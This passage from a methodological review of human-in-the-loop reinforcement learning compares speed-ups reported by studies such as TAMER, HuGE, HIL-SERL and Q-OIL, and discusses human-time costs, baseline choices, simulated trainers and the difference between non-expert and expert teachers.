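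These runs lasted only 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other, about a tenth as long as those with simulated people. HIL-SERL's failure therefore shows that it learns slowly at first, not that it can't learn the tasks. Every method used human help, so the experiment doesn't measure how much that help speeds up learning.

### Results on physical robots

One person trained a real Franka arm to put a pen in a bowl, undo a shirt button and insert a peg. Training started from 10 to 20 demonstrations and lasted up to 10,000 steps per task. Teegavarapu and colleagues report that Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50 per cent higher than the other methods', with almost 30 per cent less human effort. It also achieved 90 per cent more successes per thousand steps on average. On one task, the researchers gave the other methods extra training steps so that those methods would succeed at least sometimes.

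The final tests used 20 attempts for the pen task and 10 for each of the other tasks. With 10 attempts, a lead of 10 percentage points is one extra success. One person did all the training, so the results also can't show whether Q-OIL would keep its lead with other trainers.

Two harder tasks required a two-armed robot. In one, it had to pick up a bottle, stretch open the side pocket of a backpack and insert the bottle. In the other, it had to take a test tube of coffee beans from a rack and pour at least half of them into a beaker. The robot began with a vision-language-action model, a network trained in advance to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers adapted this model to each task with 25 demonstrations and then froze it. As in Res-HIL, the robot learned corrections to add to the frozen model's actions.

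| | Bag: Q-OIL | Bag: BC+RL | Coffee: Q-OIL | Coffee: BC+RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test attempts | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Completed the whole task | 50% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Training steps under human control | 18.1% | 25.2% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

Both methods greatly improved the robot's performance on the first part of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the test tube. Their results differed on the second part, inserting the bottle or pouring the beans.

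On the bag task, the gap between 15 successes and none is far too large to be luck in testing, although a second training run might have gone differently. The coffee result is much less certain, because seven successes against three, with ten attempts each, could easily be chance (p is about 0.18 by Fisher's exact test).

Q-OIL reduced the share of steps under human control by 28 per cent on the bag task and 55 per cent on the coffee task. The number of takeovers on the bag task fell further, from 36 to 17. If the two training runs were equally long, the average takeover on that task lasted about one and a half times as long with Q-OIL as without it.

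## How far the measured speed-ups can be compared

Q-OIL outperformed other methods that also had human help, while TAMER outperformed agents that learned alone. The eight cases differ in too many ways like this to rank their gains by size. The table gives HIL-SERL and SiLRI separate rows because they have different baselines.

| Case | Trainers | Advice | Task | Unit of training | Compared with | Measure | Gain |
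|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 9 people, at least a quarter unable to program | Live | Tetris | Games | Published scores of earlier methods | Games needed to reach 50 lines | About 40 times as fast |
| Advise | 26 campus volunteers | On recorded games | Pac-Man | Games | Q-learning alone | Average score over 1,000 games | 8% and 17% on two boards |
| Newtonian Action Advice | 24 people, none expert in machine learning | Live | Radiation World | Time | Advise | Time until the person stopped training | Shorter (p = 0.0008) |
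| Crowd advice | Online workers | Live and on recorded games | Pac-Man | None | None | Quality of the advice | No learning speed measured |
| HuGE | 109 unpaid acquaintances of collaborators | On pairs of still pictures | Simulated kitchen | Steps | A simulated teacher | Success during training | Better, with no ratio given |
| GUIDE | 50 adults new to the task and the algorithm | Live | Two maze games | Minutes | DDPG alone | Success rate | Up to 30%, probably percentage points |
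| HIL-SERL | Probably the researchers | Live takeovers | Robot assembly | Robot hours | Imitation with as much human data | Success rate | 101% |
| SiLRI | One operator per task | Live takeovers | Robot handling tasks | Robot minutes | HIL-SERL | Time to 90% success | At least 50% less time |
| Q-OIL | 4 people in simulation, 1 on real robots | Live takeovers | Robot handling tasks | Steps | Other methods with human help | Success rate | 10–50% |

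Only the gains for TAMER, Advise and GUIDE are measured against agents that had no advice. The other comparisons can't be multiplied together to get a speed-up over such agents. SiLRI halves HIL-SERL's training time, but HIL-SERL's own speed-up over an unaided robot can't be calculated, because an unaided robot never succeeded at the tasks where Luo and colleagues tried one.

### Episodes, minutes and success rates

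The amount of training in an episode varies. Tetris games get longer as the agent improves, so each of TAMER's three games probably contains more moves than most of the 120 games the competing algorithm needed. Counted in moves, the speed-up would probably be less than fortyfold. In Mountain Car, episodes get shorter as the agent improves, so advice that removes the first few clumsy episodes saves a larger share of training time than of episodes.

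Training time in minutes depends on the equipment. A robot that chooses ten actions a second collects twice as much experience per minute as one that chooses five, and a faster computer can make more updates between actions. The reported time may or may not include time spent putting objects back.

Success rates don't measure time, and converting them into speed-ups requires the whole learning curve. In the hypothetical example from the first section, the advised agent is 50 percentage points ahead after 300 episodes. The unadvised agent doesn't reach that success rate until the test at episode 500, so the speed-up is about 1.7. After 500 episodes the advised agent leads by only 3 points, but the speed-up is still 1.2 because the unadvised agent takes until episode 600 to reach the same rate.

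Relative gains are also hard to compare because they depend on the baseline. Luo and colleagues report that HIL-SERL's success rate was 101 per cent higher than that of imitation. The rates were 100 and 49.7 per cent, a difference of about 50 percentage points. If imitation had already succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the relative gain could have been at most 25 per cent. Luo and colleagues also describe HIL-SERL as 1.8 times faster, but this refers to how quickly the trained robot does the job, not how quickly it learned.

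### The cost of human time

HuGE's annotators took less than two minutes on average to make 30 comparisons, or under four seconds each. At that rate, the crowd's 2,678 labels would have taken under three hours in total. The 130 labels for the real robot's sock task would have taken under nine minutes, compared with 20 hours of robot time.

These figures are estimates. Pictures from a real robot may be harder to judge, and the nine minutes exclude the five demonstrations and any waiting. Torne and colleagues also report that the study, which included a form about the annotator's background, took each person about two minutes on average, or about 3.6 hours in total for 109 people.

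An operator who has to be ready to take over must watch the whole run. HIL-SERL's memory card task therefore needed about an hour and a half of human attention and its timing belt task about six hours, plus the time for demonstrations.

Many takeover studies report the share of steps under human control, which leaves out the time the operator spends watching. By a rough estimate, PACT's operator steered for 20 minutes and HIL-SERL's for 38, a drop of almost half. But the time the operator had to be present fell by only 22 per cent.

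Whether advice is worth its cost depends on the price of each kind of time. Suppose an hour of a trainer's time costs c_h and an hour of running the agent costs c_a. If training takes T₀ hours without advice and T₁ hours with it, and the trainer spends H hours, advice saves money when

$$c_h H < c_a\,(T_0 - T_1)$$

GUIDE's trainers spent 10 minutes scoring to save about 10 minutes of training, which loses money if computer time costs less than human time. For HuGE's sock task, if robot and human time cost the same, the labels would have to shorten the run by nine minutes to cover their cost.

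With takeovers, H is roughly equal to T₁. If robot and human time cost the same, the method has to make learning more than twice as fast to save money. The required speed-up is smaller if somebody would have to supervise the unaided robot anyway, and the requirement doesn't apply if the robot can't learn the task alone.

### What can inflate a speed-up

A method looks faster when it is compared with a weak baseline. In HuGE's simulated tasks, one of the baselines was PPO with a hand-written distance formula as its reward. Torne and colleagues attribute its low scores to having done no reward engineering for either method. The comparison is a fair test of performance without that effort, but three hours spent improving the formula, about as long as the crowd spent labelling, might have closed some of the gap.

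Rerunning a rival method is better than copying its published score, but the result still depends on how well the researchers set the method up. *ReF-HIL* adapted public code for HIL-SERL, SiLRI and HG-DAgger to a different robot arm. HIL-SERL's results vary widely between studies, partly because some tasks are harder and possibly also because some studies tuned it less carefully.

Some researchers have deliberately strengthened the baselines they compare their methods with. Knox and Stone tuned their unadvised Mountain Car agents in two ways, and Zhang and colleagues updated Deep TAMER with newer training techniques before comparing it with GUIDE.

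Demonstrations given before training can also distort a comparison if only one method gets them, because some of that method's speed-up then comes from the demonstrations. Five imperfect demonstrations greatly reduced the number of steps HuGE needed in simulation. Torne and colleagues plotted the runs with and without demonstrations separately, so readers can see how much the demonstrations contributed. *ReF-HIL* began every task with 20 demonstrations.

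Gains on a narrow task may not carry over to a harder one. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an experiment in which participants programmed a way for the agent to recognise similar situations. This sped up learning in simulated football but worsened performance in Super Mario. The range of starting positions also matters. Teegavarapu and colleagues narrowed it to keep sessions short when real people supervised the simulated robots, so those results come from an easier version of the task.

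According to Zhang and colleagues, most earlier studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. Q-OIL's 48 runs with human trainers in simulation came from four people. Repeating runs with the same people gives a more precise average for those people, but it doesn't show how well others would teach.

Finally, a study can stop too early. After three games of Tetris, TAMER was far ahead, but some methods that had learned nothing by then later far outperformed it. GUIDE's comparison lasted 20 minutes, so the other methods might also have overtaken it later. Knox and Stone guarded against this in Mountain Car by giving the unadvised agents twice as many episodes.

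### How researchers simulate trainers

Simulated trainers avoid the problem of small samples, because a program can train thousands of agents. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build one. The designer starts with a source of good answers, such as a set of rules or an agent that has already learned the task. The designer then degrades those answers, for example by making some of them wrong, late or missing, or by limiting them to part of the task.

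They demonstrated this on Mountain Car. The simulated user added 1 to the reward when the car accelerated in the direction it was already moving, and subtracted 1 otherwise. They combined six levels of accuracy with six levels of availability to get 36 users, though the six that were never available are identical because they gave no feedback. Each user trained 100 agents for 100 episodes.

A small amount of mostly accurate advice helped a great deal, and further advice helped less and less. The biggest loss came when accuracy fell to 40 per cent. This is what the reward formula predicts. If a user is right with probability p, a correct action earns an average bonus of

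$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

The bonus is +0.2 at 60 per cent accuracy and −0.2 at 40 per cent, so below 50 per cent the user punishes good actions more often than it rewards them.

The experiment varied only accuracy and availability. Bignold and colleagues suggest ways to add delay, a preference for praise or blame, and goals that shift during training, but a designer has to know how strong to make each effect. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that people tend to give less feedback as a session goes on, and that a smaller share of it is positive. A simulated user with a fixed availability of 80 per cent does not reproduce the drop in the amount of feedback.

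Simulated users can also skip work that a person would have to do. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), some simulated users give advice as general rules, which they take from a complete rule set written in advance. Real users would have to think of the rules themselves. Simulated users also need a source of answers, so these tests are limited to tasks that somebody already knows how to solve at least in part.

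The choice of expert can also change the result. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, trained 100 agents to wipe a table, a task with a shorter and a longer route to success. The agent with the highest reward had mostly used the shorter route and had never visited some states. An agent with fairly even experience of both routes received less reward, but the agents it taught learned faster and collected more reward than those taught by the top scorer. A researcher who picks the highest scorer as the simulated teacher could therefore underestimate the benefit of advice.

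Even the Q-OIL study's simulated teacher, which ranked six methods as real people did, can't show how large a speed-up would be with people.

### Non-experts compared with experts

Few studies test whether non-experts teach as well as experts, and the existing comparisons are limited. Knox and Stone had only four Mountain Car trainers without a computer science background, and Zhao and colleagues had one unskilled operator. GEAR had larger groups, but its task was simple navigation.

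"Non-expert" also has several meanings. A person may know nothing about machine learning but play the game well, or understand the task but struggle with the controls. Two imitation-learning studies from 2026 describe in more detail how such people teach, but neither measures the speed of reinforcement learning, because their programs learn by copying people rather than from a task reward.

In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) had 34 people teach a program to drive a simulated racing car. Twenty-nine of them had little or no experience of developing AI. The participants demonstrated with a gamepad and decided when to stop. Half could also give written instructions, such as "Stay within the grey track", which a language model used to design the policy.

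The two groups' cars reached similar speeds on the training track, but the group with instructions used less driving data, an average of 5,455 examples compared with 9,699. If each example is one step of the simulator, which runs at 25 steps a second, that is about 3.6 minutes of driving instead of 6.5. However, the sessions with instructions lasted 36 minutes on average, compared with 28 for the others. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.110), but there is no sign that needing fewer demonstrations saved people any time.

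People also had trouble judging how well their cars would do on new tracks. The cars taught with instructions were clearly faster there, but the two groups' expectations didn't differ significantly. Someone who stops training when the car looks good on one track may stop too soon.

Zhu and colleagues excluded one participant whose car did worse than a car that only steered left. They followed a statistical rule, but the exclusion removes the kind of failure that matters if ordinary people are going to use the system.

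Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, used corrections from 14 novices and two experts from the research team. During a correction, their method mixes the person's action with the robot's own instead of giving the person full control. They compared it with HG-DAgger on two real tasks, putting a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds into a bag.

With novices' corrections, BlenDAgger improved the robot in both tasks and beat HG-DAgger in three of four comparisons. HG-DAgger's success rate at scooping almonds fell to zero in both rounds. After five rounds of the experts' corrections, the success rate at the same task was 50 per cent for BlenDAgger and 15 per cent for HG-DAgger. These results fit Zhao and colleagues' evidence that HG-DAgger depends heavily on its operator.

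Both methods gained less from novices than from experts, but skill may not be the only reason. The experts steered the real robot with a virtual reality controller and the novices with a SpaceMouse. The novices' second round also started from a policy that the experts had already improved, so the study doesn't show what happens when a robot learns from novices throughout.

### What a study should report

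These figures would make speed-ups much easier to compare:

- **Learning curves** for the advised agent and a tuned agent without advice, continued until both level off, with the time each takes to reach at least two thresholds chosen in advance.
- **Agent time** in both steps and hours, including any training before the curve begins.
- **Human time**, with separate figures for practice, demonstrations, giving advice and watching, as well as the number of pieces of advice.
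- **Help given to each method**, including its demonstrations and the effort spent on tuning it.
- **Results for each trainer**, with their experience, how the researchers recruited them and how many they excluded, and the same results for a few experts.

HuGE reports no run of the sock task without the labels, so we can't tell how many hours of robot time the nine minutes of advice saved.
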